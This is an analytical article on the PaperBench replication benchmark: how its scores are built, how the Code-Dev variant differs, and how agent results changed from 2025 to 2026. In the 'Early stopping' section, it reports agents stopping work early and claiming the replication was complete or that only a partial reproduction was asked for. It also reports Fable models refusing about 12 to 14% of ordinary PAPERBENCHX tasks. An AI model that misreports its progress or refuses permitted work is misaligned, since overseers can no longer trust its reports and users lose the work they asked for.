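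Under that softer rule, a requirement keeps 60% of its credit if a weak prerequisite fails and 20% if a strong one does. If the arrows in the image-classifier example mark strong prerequisites, the third submission would keep 20% of its credit for the run. The result depends on the run, which counts as 20% achieved, so the submission would keep 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36%, of its credit for the result. The total score would be 49%, between the 80% from averaging and the 35% from the strict dependency rule.

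Oddly, the result loses less of its credit than the run that produced it. A rubric writer could correct this by adding an arrow directly from the training procedure to the result, which would cut the result's credit to about 7% and the total to 40%. The scores would therefore still depend on human judgment about arrows and discounts, as well as weights.

These experiments support softer rules for training, where a model needs some reward for partial success in order to learn. They are weaker evidence about how to score a benchmark, where the agent doesn't need to learn from its score.

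### What partial credit reveals and conceals

The best argument for averaging is that it shows gradual progress. No agent came close to meeting every requirement for any paper in the published runs, so all-or-nothing scoring would have given them all zero. With averaging, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and GPT-4o scored 4.1%, which reflects a real difference, since Claude wrote far more of the required code. A score that stayed at zero until agents could replicate whole papers would be of little use in a benchmark meant to warn of growing research ability.

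The overall score doesn't show whether an agent replicated any results. With IterativeAgent, o1 scored 24.4%, higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with either scaffold, but o1's result-match score rounded to zero. An agent that fully replicated a quarter of the papers and ignored the rest would get about the same overall score. That agent would be much more useful to a researcher, and much more relevant to the concern about AI systems that do research by themselves.

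An average score is a reasonable measure of progress but a poor way to show that a paper has been replicated. Other benchmarks therefore report a second result alongside the average. *PAPERBENCHX* also gives the share of papers on which each agent scored above 90%. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026), which tests AI systems that carry out research projects with several claims, averages ratings of how far a system advanced each claim. It also records which claims the system established, but doesn't count this in the score.

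A table in the appendix to Starace and colleagues' paper breaks down each agent's score by kind of requirement. This is the closest thing PaperBench has to a count of replicated results or papers.

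## Scores on the full benchmark by kind of requirement

In early 2025, Starace and colleagues tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and DeepSeek's R1. Using BasicAgent, each model attempted all 20 papers three times, with 12 hours and one A10 GPU per attempt. Then o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the papers again with IterativeAgent. The team also tried to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet but couldn't finish because of Anthropic's rate limits.

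All of these models are now far behind the best ones, so their scores show how models performed in early 2025. These scores are still the most informative for the full benchmark, because the team broke them down by kind of requirement. The table gives them in percent, with standard errors.

| Agent | Replication Score | Code-development | Execution | Result-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BasicAgent, 12 hours** | | | | |
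| o3-mini | 2.6 ± 0.2 | 5.1 ± 0.8 | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.4 ± 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2 ± 0.2 | 5.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 ± 0.1 | 7.7 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0 ± 0.3 | 9.8 ± 0.0 | 1.0 ± 0.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| o1 | 13.2 ± 0.3 | 19.5 ± 1.2 | 5.7 ± 0.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 ± 0.8 | 35.4 ± 0.8 | 1.8 ± 0.7 | 0.7 ± 0.3 |
| **IterativeAgent, 12 hours** | | | | |
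| o3-mini | 8.5 ± 0.8 | 16.4 ± 1.4 | 0.6 ± 0.4 | 0.3 ± 0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.1 ± 0.1 | 27.5 ± 1.6 | 1.1 ± 0.1 | 0.9 ± 0.4 |
| o1 | 24.4 ± 0.7 | 43.3 ± 1.1 | 4.5 ± 1.5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| **IterativeAgent, 36 hours** | | | | |
| o1 | 26.0 ± 0.3 | 42.4 ± 1.0 | 7.4 ± 1.1 | 1.4 ± 0.1 |
| **People, 48 hours, three papers** | | | | |
| Best of three attempts | 41.4 | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

The errors reflect how much an agent's average over the 20 papers varied between runs. They don't account for mistakes by the judge. The last column, which Starace and colleagues label "Results Analysis", corresponds to the result-match requirements.

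In the 2025 scores, every agent did far better on code than on execution. The highest execution score was 7.4% and the highest result-match score was 1.4%, both from o1 with 36 hours. These two kinds of score are so low that it is often unclear whether agents did worse on results than on execution. With IterativeAgent, for example, Claude scored 1.1% on execution and 0.9% on results, a difference well within the error.

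The ranking of agents also depends on the kind of requirement. With BasicAgent, Claude scored 35.4% on code and o1 scored 19.5%, but o1 scored about three times as high as Claude on execution. The execution difference of 3.9 points is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude still has a much higher overall score because code carries more than half of the weight.

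Scores on a single paper could vary widely between runs. With IterativeAgent, o3-mini scored 68.0%, 54.2% and 14.4% in three attempts at the paper on estimating the parameters of simulations. That paper accounted for more than a quarter of o3-mini's average across all 20 papers. In the same setup, o1 scored 21.4%, 0.0% and 28.9% on the differential-equations paper. Starace and colleagues recommend running the benchmark several times for this reason.

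Some papers were hard for every agent. The best average on a paper about fine-tuning reinforcement learning models was 9.8%, by o1 with IterativeAgent.

Two details slightly affect the totals. Ten runs scored zero for using blacklisted pages, all of them from low-scoring agents (six from Gemini, three from R1 and one from GPT-4o). Claude's published scores on the individual papers average 19.8%, while Starace and colleagues give its headline score as 21.0%. They don't explain the difference, but Claude has the highest BasicAgent score either way.

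### Early stopping and the second scaffold

In preliminary trials, some models described a plan to replicate the paper but never started, and others began work without reading the whole paper. Models such as o1, which reason at length before they answer, often tried to finish the task in one huge message. Starace and colleagues adjusted BasicAgent's instructions to discourage these behaviors.

Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early in the main experiment. In the logs, they claimed that the replication was complete or that they had hit a problem they couldn't solve. Most of the time, they justified stopping by claiming that their instructions asked for only a partial reproduction. None of the agents planned well for the limited time, and o3-mini also had trouble using its tools.

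IterativeAgent removes the option to stop and asks the model to take only the next step at every turn. This raised o1's Replication Score from 13.2% to 24.4% and o3-mini's from 2.6% to 8.5%, but Claude's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. Starace and colleagues think the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better. They suspect Claude would have beaten o1 if they had removed the option to stop without changing the prompts. Because they changed both together, their results don't measure the effect of each change separately.

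All of o1's improvement was in code development, where its score rose from 19.5% to 43.3%. Its execution score went from 5.7% to 4.5%, a change within the error, and its result-match score stayed at zero. Similarly, o3-mini's code-development score tripled, while its other two scores barely moved.

Forcing these agents to keep working therefore led them to write much more acceptable code, but it did not produce more successful runs. o1's total score almost doubled, which overstates how much better it became at replicating papers.

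### Three times as long for o1

Starace and colleagues also ran o1 with IterativeAgent for 36 hours and saved its submission every hour. On four papers, they graded the versions from hours 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36. The score mostly stopped rising after the first hour. They concluded that o1 could write a lot of code quickly at the start but couldn't then work out how to improve its submission.

Over all 20 papers, the 36-hour runs averaged 26.0%, 1.6 points more than the 12-hour runs. With the longer runs, the code-development score barely changed, from 43.3% to 42.4%, while execution rose from 4.5% to 7.4% and result-match from 0.0% to 1.4%.

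The extra day may have brought some progress on running experiments, though the total score barely reflects it. The rise in execution is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be chance. The rise in result-match seems more likely to be real because the reported errors are tiny, but errors calculated from two or three runs are unreliable. Even if both gains are real, o1 matched only about one seventieth of the results by weight after a day and a half.

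The reproduce.sh scripts ran for 5.5 minutes on average, which is consistent with these low scores. A script can finish quickly because it crashes or runs a tiny version of an experiment, or because the agent left the experiment out. Starace and colleagues don't report how common each cause was.

### How people did

For comparison, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning, from universities including Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. Applicants had to pass a CV review and a technical test. The team collected three independent attempts at each of four papers and matched people to the papers they felt most confident about.

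The participants worked part-time and received the same paper, addendum and rules as the agents, with almost the same instructions. Most attempts used an A10 GPU, but four used a faster A100 because A10s were unavailable. Participants could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the baseline measures how researchers perform with early-2025 AI tools.

After a week, the team graded the three attempts at each paper and let only the best one continue, for up to three more weeks. The recorded hours include time when a participant's machine ran experiments unattended. One of the four selected attempts ended at 24 hours, so the 48-hour results cover only three papers.

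At 48 hours, the best human attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1 on the same three papers. o1 was ahead at first, perhaps because people needed time to read and understand the paper, but people overtook it after 24 hours. The comparison somewhat favors people because the human figure uses the best of three attempts, while o1's appears to be an average of its runs.

People also scored highest on code-development (72.4%), lower on execution (20.4%) and lowest on result-match (8.9%). From code-development to execution, their score fell by more points than o1's but by a smaller proportion. Their execution score was 28% of their code-development score, compared with 17% for o1 with 36 hours and 5% for Claude with BasicAgent. Their result-match score was 44% of their execution score, compared with 19% for o1 with 36 hours.

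These ratios are only a rough comparison. The agents' scores by kind cover all 20 papers, but people attempted only three, and Starace and colleagues didn't publish o1's split for those three, which may have been easier or harder to run than the rest. The ratios also don't give the fraction of code that works, because execution requirements cover different steps from code-development requirements and have their own weights.

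The human scores are mainly useful for showing how hard the result-match requirements are. Trained researchers who had 48 hours, working on papers they had some confidence about, met less than a tenth of these requirements by weight. So a low result-match score after 12 hours does not by itself show that an agent lacks a skill that researchers have.

### Full-benchmark scores from 2026

*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed newer scores. It introduces AiScientist, a scaffold in which a coordinating agent hands work to specialist agents that read the paper being replicated, set priorities, write code or run experiments. The specialists record their plans, decisions and failed runs in shared files, so an agent that takes over later can read what happened rather than rely on a short summary from the coordinator.

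Chen and colleagues tested AiScientist with GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For comparison, they ran BasicAgent and IterativeAgent with the same two models, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.5. Each agent had 24 hours per paper and one Nvidia H20, a much larger graphics processor than the A10. GPT-5.4 was the judge.

| Model and scaffold | Average score | Lowest paper | Highest paper | Cost per paper |
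|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, BasicAgent | 19.26% | 5.87% | 53.51% | $6.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, IterativeAgent | 20.60% | 3.05% | 60.24% | $27.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, AiScientist | 30.52% | 10.11% | 64.94% | $15.67 |
| GLM-5, BasicAgent | 22.58% | 3.69% | 51.45% | $4.90 |
| GLM-5, IterativeAgent | 22.37% | 0.27% | 47.91% | $54.90 |
| GLM-5, AiScientist | 33.73% | 8.34% | 61.11% | $12.20 |
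| GPT-5.5, Codex | 29.45% | 1.50% | 57.11% | $33.05 |

These are Replication Scores. Chen and colleagues did not publish scores by kind of requirement, and they report no error estimates for PaperBench. Grading all 20 papers a single time cost them about $832, which they say limited how often they could repeat the evaluation.

Claude's three runs in 2025 had a standard error of 0.8 points, which implies that single passes through the benchmark typically differ from the average by about 1.4 points, and from each other by about 2. If the 2026 agents varied as much, AiScientist's gains of 9.92 and 11.15 points over the better of the two older scaffolds are far too large to be due to chance. It also beat both older scaffolds on every paper with both models. The 4.28-point lead of AiScientist with GLM-5 over Codex is probably real too, but the 1-point lead with Gemini 3 Flash could easily be noise.

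AiScientist and Codex used different models, so AiScientist's lead doesn't show that it is the better scaffold. With GLM-5, AiScientist scored lower than Codex on six of the 20 papers. The largest gap was on a paper about a technique for making language models follow their prompts more closely, where Codex scored 32.31% and AiScientist 14.81%.

These scores are harder to compare with those from 2025. GLM-5 scored 22.37% with IterativeAgent, slightly less than o1, which used the same scaffold but had half the time and a smaller processor. This may be because GPT-5.4 is a stricter judge than o3-mini, or because the old prompts don't suit newer models. On the forgetting paper, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 9.35%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 29.7% in 2025. This doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is worse at this kind of research, because one run on one paper can go badly and the two scores come from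 different judges.

The fall in cost is clearer. Starace and colleagues estimated that a single 12-hour attempt by o1 with IterativeAgent cost $400. AiScientist with GLM-5 ran for twice as long and cost about a thirtieth as much per paper.

The paper on fine-tuning reinforcement learning models again had the lowest score for Codex and for AiScientist with both models. No 2025 agent had averaged more than 9.8% on it.

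### What made AiScientist score higher

Chen and colleagues tested how much the shared files mattered by rerunning AiScientist with GLM-5 without them. The average fell by 6.41 points, to about 27.3%. That was still 4.74 points above the simpler scaffold, so dividing the work among specialist agents probably helped too.

Chen and colleagues did the same on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 machine-learning competitions. Without the shared files, the agents submitted valid entries almost as often, but the share of competitions in which they won a medal fell by 31.82 points. Chen and colleagues infer that the files help agents only a little in producing a first version that runs, but a lot in improving it.

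If the same were true on PaperBench, removing the files would lower result-match scores more than code-development scores. But the published totals can't confirm this, because a loss of 6.41 points could come from any of the three kinds of requirement.

Chen and colleagues also compared how agents spent their steps on papers where they scored high and where they scored low. On its high-scoring papers, AiScientist spent more of its effort on validation (checking whether the submission worked) and ran fewer experiments than on its low-scoring ones. Without the shared files, it did more coding and ran more experiments on its high-scoring papers. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with good records can spend their time checking work instead of redoing it.

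Validation may well raise scores, since a submission has to work on a fresh machine to earn anything beyond code marks. But the comparison is between different papers, and an easy paper could explain both a high score and extra validation, because the agent may finish the code early and have time left for checks. A better test would vary the amount of validation on the same papers.

### Scores in OpenAI's safety reports

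OpenAI kept using PaperBench in its safety reports through 2025, but not the full set of papers. Its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used PaperBench-10, a subset of 10 papers that each need less than 10 gigabytes of external data. The agents could not browse the web. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored higher than GPT-5.1. A month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex had achieved the highest score yet among its models on the same subset.

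Both reports show the scores in a chart and do not split them by kind of requirement. The scores also aren't comparable with the 20-paper averages, because papers with small datasets may be easier to run, while the ban on browsing makes the task harder. In both cases, OpenAI judged that the model fell short of its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which it defines as matching a capable mid-career research engineer. It based that judgment on several tests, including PaperBench.

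OpenAI's March 2026 report on GPT-5.4 Thinking no longer included PaperBench among the self-improvement tests, and its April report on GPT-5.5 also omitted the benchmark. The GPT-5.5 score in the table above therefore comes from outside researchers.

### What the 2026 totals can reveal

The highest total, 33.73%, is well below the estimated 51% to 59% that flawless code could earn without being run, so it could come from very different mixes of code and working experiments. The table shows some of these mixes, assuming code carries 55% of the weight.

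| Combined score on execution and result-match | Code-development score needed for a total of 33.73% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 61% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 30% | 37% |

In the first row, the agent writes much more acceptable code than o1 did in 2025 but runs none of it successfully. In the third row, it writes about as much acceptable code as o1 and meets a fifth of the other requirements, far more than any 2025 agent. The second and third rows seem more plausible than the first because AiScientist has an agent dedicated to running experiments, but the total is equally consistent with all four rows.

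Scores on single papers are only slightly more informative. AiScientist with GLM-5 scored 61.11% on a paper about approximating probability distributions and 58.76% on the differential-equations paper. Both scores are near or above the average ceiling for code alone, and most leaves in both rubrics are execution requirements. Successful runs are therefore most likely to be found on these two papers, though each paper has its own ceiling.

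Comparing papers with different rubrics gives an indirect test of whether AiScientist's advantage comes only from better code. If it does, the advantage should not be larger on papers whose rubrics consist mostly of execution and result-match requirements. Code-development requirements make up less than 40% of the leaves in six of the 20 rubrics and at least 49% in the other 14. With GLM-5, AiScientist beat the better of the two older scaffolds by an average of 15.0 points on those six papers and 5.6 points on the other 14.

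This suggests that some of the gain came from running experiments. But the evidence is weak, because most of the difference comes from two papers. The differential-equations paper gained 33.0 points and a reinforcement learning paper gained 24.7. With Gemini 3 Flash, the averages were much closer, at 9.4 and 7.1 points. The number of leaves is also a poor guide to their weight in the score.

Chen and colleagues could settle the question without rerunning anything, because the grading records of any full PaperBench evaluation already contain the marks for each kind of leaf.

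### The nearest current split

*PAPERBENCHX* reports scores by stage for ten agents that use much newer models. Its "modeling" requirements cover the scientific model and its settings, "execution" covers running the software, and "validation" covers the analysis and whether the results support the paper's claim. The table shows the five agents with the highest overall scores and the average of all ten.

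| Agent | Overall | Modeling | Execution | Validation | Papers scoring above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% | 14.0% |
| Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% | 12.9% |
| Fable 5 | 58.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 50.4% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% | 9.7% |
| Opus 5 | 52.5% | 67.0% | 67.2% | 47.8% | 7.5% |
| Average of ten agents | 49.3% | 62.7% | 61.8% | 42.9% | 8.6% |

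Fable 5.1 refused about 12% of the tasks and Fable 5 about 14%. Their scores on those tasks come from Opus 5, which took over automatically.

On average, agents here did almost as well on execution as on modeling, and some did slightly better on execution. The large drop in scores came later, at validation, whereas on PaperBench it comes between code and execution.

Better models are probably part of the reason, but the two benchmarks also measure different things. PaperBench gives credit for code that has never run, while *PAPERBENCHX* credits only what the evaluator can verify from the outputs of a fresh run. A submission that crashes immediately therefore loses its modeling marks along with its execution marks, and that rule alone would bring the two scores closer together.

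The tasks are also easier to get running. Each concerns a key experiment instead of a whole paper, and the agent starts in an environment where an expert has already installed the scientific software and completed the experiment. The agent gets a starter version of reproduce.sh and a list of the outputs it must produce. A PaperBench agent has to work out all of this from the paper and general instructions.

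The two benchmarks also weight their overall scores differently. In *PAPERBENCHX*, the overall scores are closer to the validation scores than to the other two, which implies that validation carries roughly two thirds of the weight. On PaperBench, code carries more than half. A score of 59% on *PAPERBENCHX* is therefore much better evidence of successful experiments than the same score on PaperBench.

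Even with recent models and a prepared environment, code that ran successfully often failed to reproduce the paper's result. On a task involving a device that passes light between an optical fiber and a chip, GPT-6 Astra earned every execution mark but only 41.9% of the validation marks.

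## PaperBench Code-Dev and why its scores are higher

The full benchmark requires a GPU for the agent, another for the graders' run, and a judge that marks hundreds of requirements per paper, so Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev. It has the same 20 papers and rubrics, but the graders don't run reproduce.sh. The judge marks only the code-development requirements and skips the execution and result-match requirements, which make up 4,642 of the 8,316 leaves.

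The same code can score much higher under these rules. For example, the image-classifier submission that scored 35% under its full rubric would score 80% if the judge marked only its code and the remaining requirements kept their places in the tree.

Code-Dev requires no GPU at either stage. With o3-mini as the judge, grading costs about $10 per paper instead of $66. This 85% saving is larger than the 56% cut in the number of leaves, so the average cost of grading a leaf also fell, from about 16 cents to 5. Starace and colleagues don't explain why, but one possible reason is that the judge no longer has to read logs and output files.

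The PaperBench paper estimates that agents need only half as long on Code-Dev, because they don't have to run experiments. At $400 per 12-hour attempt with o1, one pass through the full benchmark cost $8,000 for the agent and $1,320 for the judge. For Code-Dev, the estimates are $4,000 and $200.

Starace and colleagues also tried to cut grading costs while keeping all three kinds of requirement. They merged the lower levels of a rubric so that the judge gave one score to a group of requirements. On one submission, this cut the cost tenfold and barely changed the score. They describe the results as preliminary, since the method worked poorly in other cases. Merging requirements also wouldn't remove the need for a GPU.

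### Better code or an easier average

With IterativeAgent, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark. The 19-point gap may exist because agents write better code when they don't have to spend time getting it to run. Alternatively, the code may be no better, and the average may be higher only because Code-Dev excludes the requirements on which agents score close to zero.

On Code-Dev, o1 scores almost the same as it does on code development in its full runs, which helps to separate these explanations. If dropping the need to run experiments had led o1 to write better code, its Code-Dev score should be higher.

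| o1 with IterativeAgent | Score |
|---|---|
| Full benchmark, all requirements | 24.4 ± 0.7% |
| Full benchmark, code-development requirements only | 43.3 ± 1.1% |
| Code-Dev | 43.4 ± 0.8% |

The difference of 0.1 points has a standard error of about 1.4. Chance could therefore hide an improvement of two or three points, but not one of 19. Almost all of the increase in o1's score on Code-Dev comes from removing the harder requirements.

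This is strong evidence about o1 but weaker evidence about agents in general. Extra time did little for o1 in its 36-hour runs, so skipping the experiments could hardly have helped it. An agent that uses its whole time limit productively might write more code if it didn't have to run experiments.

The effect could also go the other way, because an agent that never runs its code may miss mistakes and write worse code. Code-Dev doesn't forbid agents from running their code, and several systems built for it test their code before submitting it. But running the code raises an agent's score only if it leads to improvements that the judge can see in the code.

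### Predicting a full score from a Code-Dev score

Starace and colleagues also measured how well o1's Code-Dev scores predict its full scores. The correlation was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They call this a weak correlation and recommend Code-Dev only as a rough first indication of performance on the full benchmark. Their fitted line is

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05,

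with both scores written as fractions. For o1's average of 43.4%, it gives 0.45 × 0.434 + 0.05 = 0.245, or 24.5%. The actual score was 24.4%, but this close match is not a successful prediction. The usual method of fitting a line makes it pass through the average of the data, so it would match o1's average however weak the correlation was.

The correlation of 0.48 is a better guide to the line's accuracy. It means that differences in Code-Dev scores account for only 23% of the variation in full scores (0.48 squared is 0.23). Starace and colleagues don't say what the data points were, but they were probably o1's scores on separate papers. In that case, a prediction for a single paper would typically be off by about 10 points, which is a lot when the average full score is 24.4%.

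The highest Code-Dev score published by late 2026 is 93.0%, for Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Max. The line predicts a full PaperBench score of 0.45 × 0.93 + 0.05 = 0.469, or 46.9%. This prediction is unreliable because o1 averaged 43.4%, so few of the data points are likely to be near 93%, and the relationship may not hold that far from them.

A more specific problem is that the line reflects o1's results, and o1's score on the full benchmark came almost entirely from code. For a perfect Code-Dev score, the line predicts 50% on the full benchmark, roughly what flawless code would earn if none of it ran. A model that also gets its experiments to work would score well above the line.

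The next table shows how much this matters if code carries 55% of the weight, as estimated earlier, and the model would score 93% on code in a full run.

| Combined score on execution and result-match | Full score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 51% |
| 25% | 62% |
| 50% | 74% |
| 75% | 85% |

The line's prediction of 46.9% is below even the top row, so it is closer to a minimum than a best guess. But the other rows are only possibilities, because a Code-Dev score does not measure execution or results.

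The relationship is much closer across agents than across papers, at least in the 2025 data. Across the ten combinations of model, scaffold and time limit that Starace and colleagues tested on the full benchmark, the correlation between the code-development score and the Replication Score is above 0.99, partly because those agents earned most of their points from code. Code scores were therefore a good way to rank agents in 2025, but they would become less reliable as some agents learned to run experiments and others didn't.

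### Scores since 2025

Code-Dev soon became popular with academic groups building systems that turn papers into code. The table shows the main published scores. A dash means the source doesn't give that detail.

| Date | Scaffold and model | Papers | Time per paper | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | IterativeAgent, o1 | 20 | – | o3-mini | 43.4% |
| 2025 | PaperCoder, o3-mini | 20 | – | – | 45.1% or 51.1% |
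| 2025 | AutoReproduce | 20 | – | – | 49.6% |
| 2025 | Deep-Reproducer, GPT-5 | 20 | – | – | 63.2% |
| October 2025 | IterativeAgent with xKG, DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | Limit of 1 hour | o3-mini | 35.2% (best of 3) |
| October 2025 | PaperCoder with xKG, DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | – | o3-mini | 60.3% (best of 3) |
| December 2025 | DeepCode, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | – | o3-mini | 73.5% |
| August 2026 | ReproAgent, Gemini 3 Flash | 20 | Average of 5.6 hours | – | 39.7% |
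| August 2026 | ReproAgent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | Average of 9.3 hours | – | 73.7% |
| August 2026 | BasicAgent, Qwen3.7-Max | – | Limit of 12 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.8% |
| August 2026 | BasicAgent, Claude Opus 4.8 | – | Limit of 12 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% |
| August 2026 | BasicAgent, Claude Fable 5 | – | Limit of 12 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.8% |
| August 2026 | BasicAgent, GPT-5.6 Sol | – | Limit of 12 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% |
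| August 2026 | BasicAgent, Qwen3.8-Max | – | Limit of 12 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% |

PaperCoder, the system in *Paper2Code* (2025), plans a repository, works out the details of each file, and then writes the files in dependency order. It has two scores because later papers report different figures. *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives 45.1%, and *DeepCode* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives 51.1%. *ReproAgent* is also the source of the scores for Deep-Reproducer and AutoReproduce, which searches the papers cited by the target paper for useful material.

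*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) introduced xKG, a library of techniques and short working programs that an agent can consult. A language model builds the library by picking out the techniques in a target paper, finding related papers with public code, and turning parts of that code into small tested modules. The library excludes repositories on PaperBench's blacklists.

The xKG scores are not directly comparable with the others because they cover five papers instead of 20, and each is the best of three attempts, which raises the scores. Comparisons within the study are more reliable because the rules were the same with and without the library. Adding xKG raised PaperCoder's score from 52.2% to 60.3% with DeepSeek-R1, and from 42.3% to 53.2% with o3-mini.

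*Reflective Paper-to-Code Reproduction Enabled by Fine-Grained Verification* (2025) describes another system, RePro, which extracts hundreds of pass-or-fail criteria from a paper and revises its code until it meets them. Hu and colleagues list its score with o3-mini, 62.6%, separately from the Code-Dev scores because it uses a different measure.

The last five scores come from the model page for Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba (2026) announced on August 3. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, averaged three runs for each model. The team labels the row "PaperBench" in its results table and mentions Code-Dev only in a note underneath. Qwen3.8-Max's score of 93% covers only code that the judge read, but a reader who missed the note could conclude that the model had replicated 93% of the papers' content.

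Qwen gives no error estimates, so the order of the top three models is uncertain. Qwen3.8-Max beat Fable 5 by 4.2 points on Code-Dev, but in the same table it trailed Fable 5 by 12 to 15 points on three other coding benchmarks. Some of Fable 5's scores may include a fallback model's answers, as on *PAPERBENCHX*.

The overall rise is much too large for such details to explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.4% on code-development requirements in 2025, compared with 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max. Both used BasicAgent and a 12-hour limit. The judges were different, and newer models may have seen the papers' code in training. Still, models clearly became far better at writing the code these rubrics require, and the scale now has little room at the top to tell the best models apart.

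### Better models and better scaffolds

Both models and scaffolds contributed to the rise. Li and colleagues compared scaffolds on five papers. DeepCode scored 84.8%, while Claude Code and Cursor, two commercial coding tools, scored 58.7% and 58.4% with the same model. OpenAI's Codex scored 40.0% with a different model.

DeepCode first condenses the paper into a detailed plan for the repository. As it writes each file, it saves a short summary of what the file does and how other files can use it. For the next file, it reads only the plan and the relevant summaries. This keeps the model's input short, so details from the paper are less likely to get lost among thousands of lines of earlier code. Finally, DeepCode runs the program on test data and fixes any errors.

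ReproAgent, Hu and colleagues' system, uses a checklist instead. It extracts about 34 requirements from each paper, such as a formula for the training objective or a set of methods to compare, assigns each one to a file, and checks the finished code against the list. Hu and colleagues designed the checklist to prevent a common failure in which a program runs but leaves out what is specific to the paper.

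One example is a paper about adapting image classifiers by adding a learned pattern to each picture. Without the checklist, ReproAgent with Gemini 3 Flash still wrote a program that ran, but it left out several of the comparison methods named in the paper. Its score on that paper fell from 53.8% to 21.3%.

This approach suits Code-Dev particularly well because the rubric is a long list of things the code should contain. A system that makes its own list from the paper and works through it has a good chance of covering the same items. This is a legitimate way to improve, since a replication needs all those pieces. But it mostly helps an agent include more of the paper, and a method included in the code may still not train successfully.

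Hu and colleagues also tested ReproAgent without each of its two main sources of information in turn. Removing the checklist lowered the average score across all 20 papers by 14.1 points, and removing code from related repositories lowered it by 18.1.

The conclusion about related code is doubtful. The score fell on every paper when Hu and colleagues removed related code, even though ReproAgent had found no usable repositories for more than half of the papers. The complete system also used about 17.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per paper, while the two reduced versions used between 4.0 and 4.4 million. Some of the loss in both tests may therefore come from doing less work. Each version also had only one attempt at each paper.

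The xKG experiments give better evidence that related code helps. On a paper about adapting image generators to new subjects with little data, BasicAgent with o3-mini scored 11.6% without the library and 13.9% with a version built for other papers. When the library was expanded to cover this paper and one more, the score rose to 44.6%. The gains were smaller or absent on some papers with very new methods, because there was less existing code to borrow. Agents also sometimes copied a generic version of a technique and missed what was different about the paper's version.

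The choice of model can matter more than the scaffold. ReproAgent scored 73.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and only 39.7% with Gemini 3 Flash. On the forgetting paper, the scores were 87.6% and 16.8%. By August 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 80.3% with the much simpler BasicAgent. That is higher than DeepCode or ReproAgent had scored with the older Claude model. The judges differed, so the margin is uncertain, but newer models seem to need less of the planning and bookkeeping that DeepCode and ReproAgent provide.

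### Claims to beat human experts

Li and colleagues say that DeepCode surpasses human experts. It averaged 75.9% on three papers, compared with 72.4% for the best human attempts in Starace and colleagues' study. o3-mini judged both on the same papers, which makes the comparison fairer than most, but it still doesn't support the claim very well.

The lead is 3.5 points, and Li and colleagues report an error of 4.5 points for DeepCode's average, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The result also depends on the choice of system and papers. ReproAgent has a slightly higher average than DeepCode over all 20 papers, but on these three it scores 76.9%, 76.8% and 58.5%, an average of 70.7%, which is below the human figure.

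The people were also doing a different task, the full benchmark, and 72.4% is only the code-development part of their score. Their 48 hours therefore included time spent getting experiments to run. DeepCode ran tests too, but its score depended only on its code.

People might well have written more code if code had been their only task. o1 showed no such benefit in the comparison, but it had stopped making much progress after an hour, while people were still improving after a day. Running experiments was therefore more likely to take time away from coding for people than for o1.

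Other differences favor the people. They could use AI assistants, and their score is the best of three attempts, while DeepCode's is an average of three. It is unclear whether these advantages outweigh the burden of running experiments. A study in which researchers attempted Code-Dev would avoid this problem.

Li and colleagues' introduction makes the comparison more confusing by giving a "replication score" of 42.4% for o1 and 72.4% for humans, when both are code-development scores. The Replication Scores are 26.0% for o1 over 20 papers and 41.4% for humans on three. A system would have to beat 41.4% to show that it replicates those three papers better than the participants did, and DeepCode's Code-Dev score can't be compared with that figure.

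The evidence on code is stronger for the 2026 models. Their best scores are about 20 points above the human figure, too wide a gap to dismiss as chance. The scores cover different sets of papers and come from different judges, but the best models probably now write more of the required code than the participants did in 48 hours with early-2025 tools. Code-Dev doesn't show whether they would also get more of it to run.

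### Comparisons with full scores from 2026

The two variants share a name and a set of papers, so their scores are sometimes compared as if they were equivalent. Hu and colleagues compare ReproAgent's 73.7% on Code-Dev with the 19.8% that BasicAgent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged on the full benchmark, a lead of 53.9 points. BasicAgent's code-development score with the same model, which they give in their appendix, was 35.4%. This reduces the lead to 38.3 points, and part of the remaining lead comes from ReproAgent's newer model.

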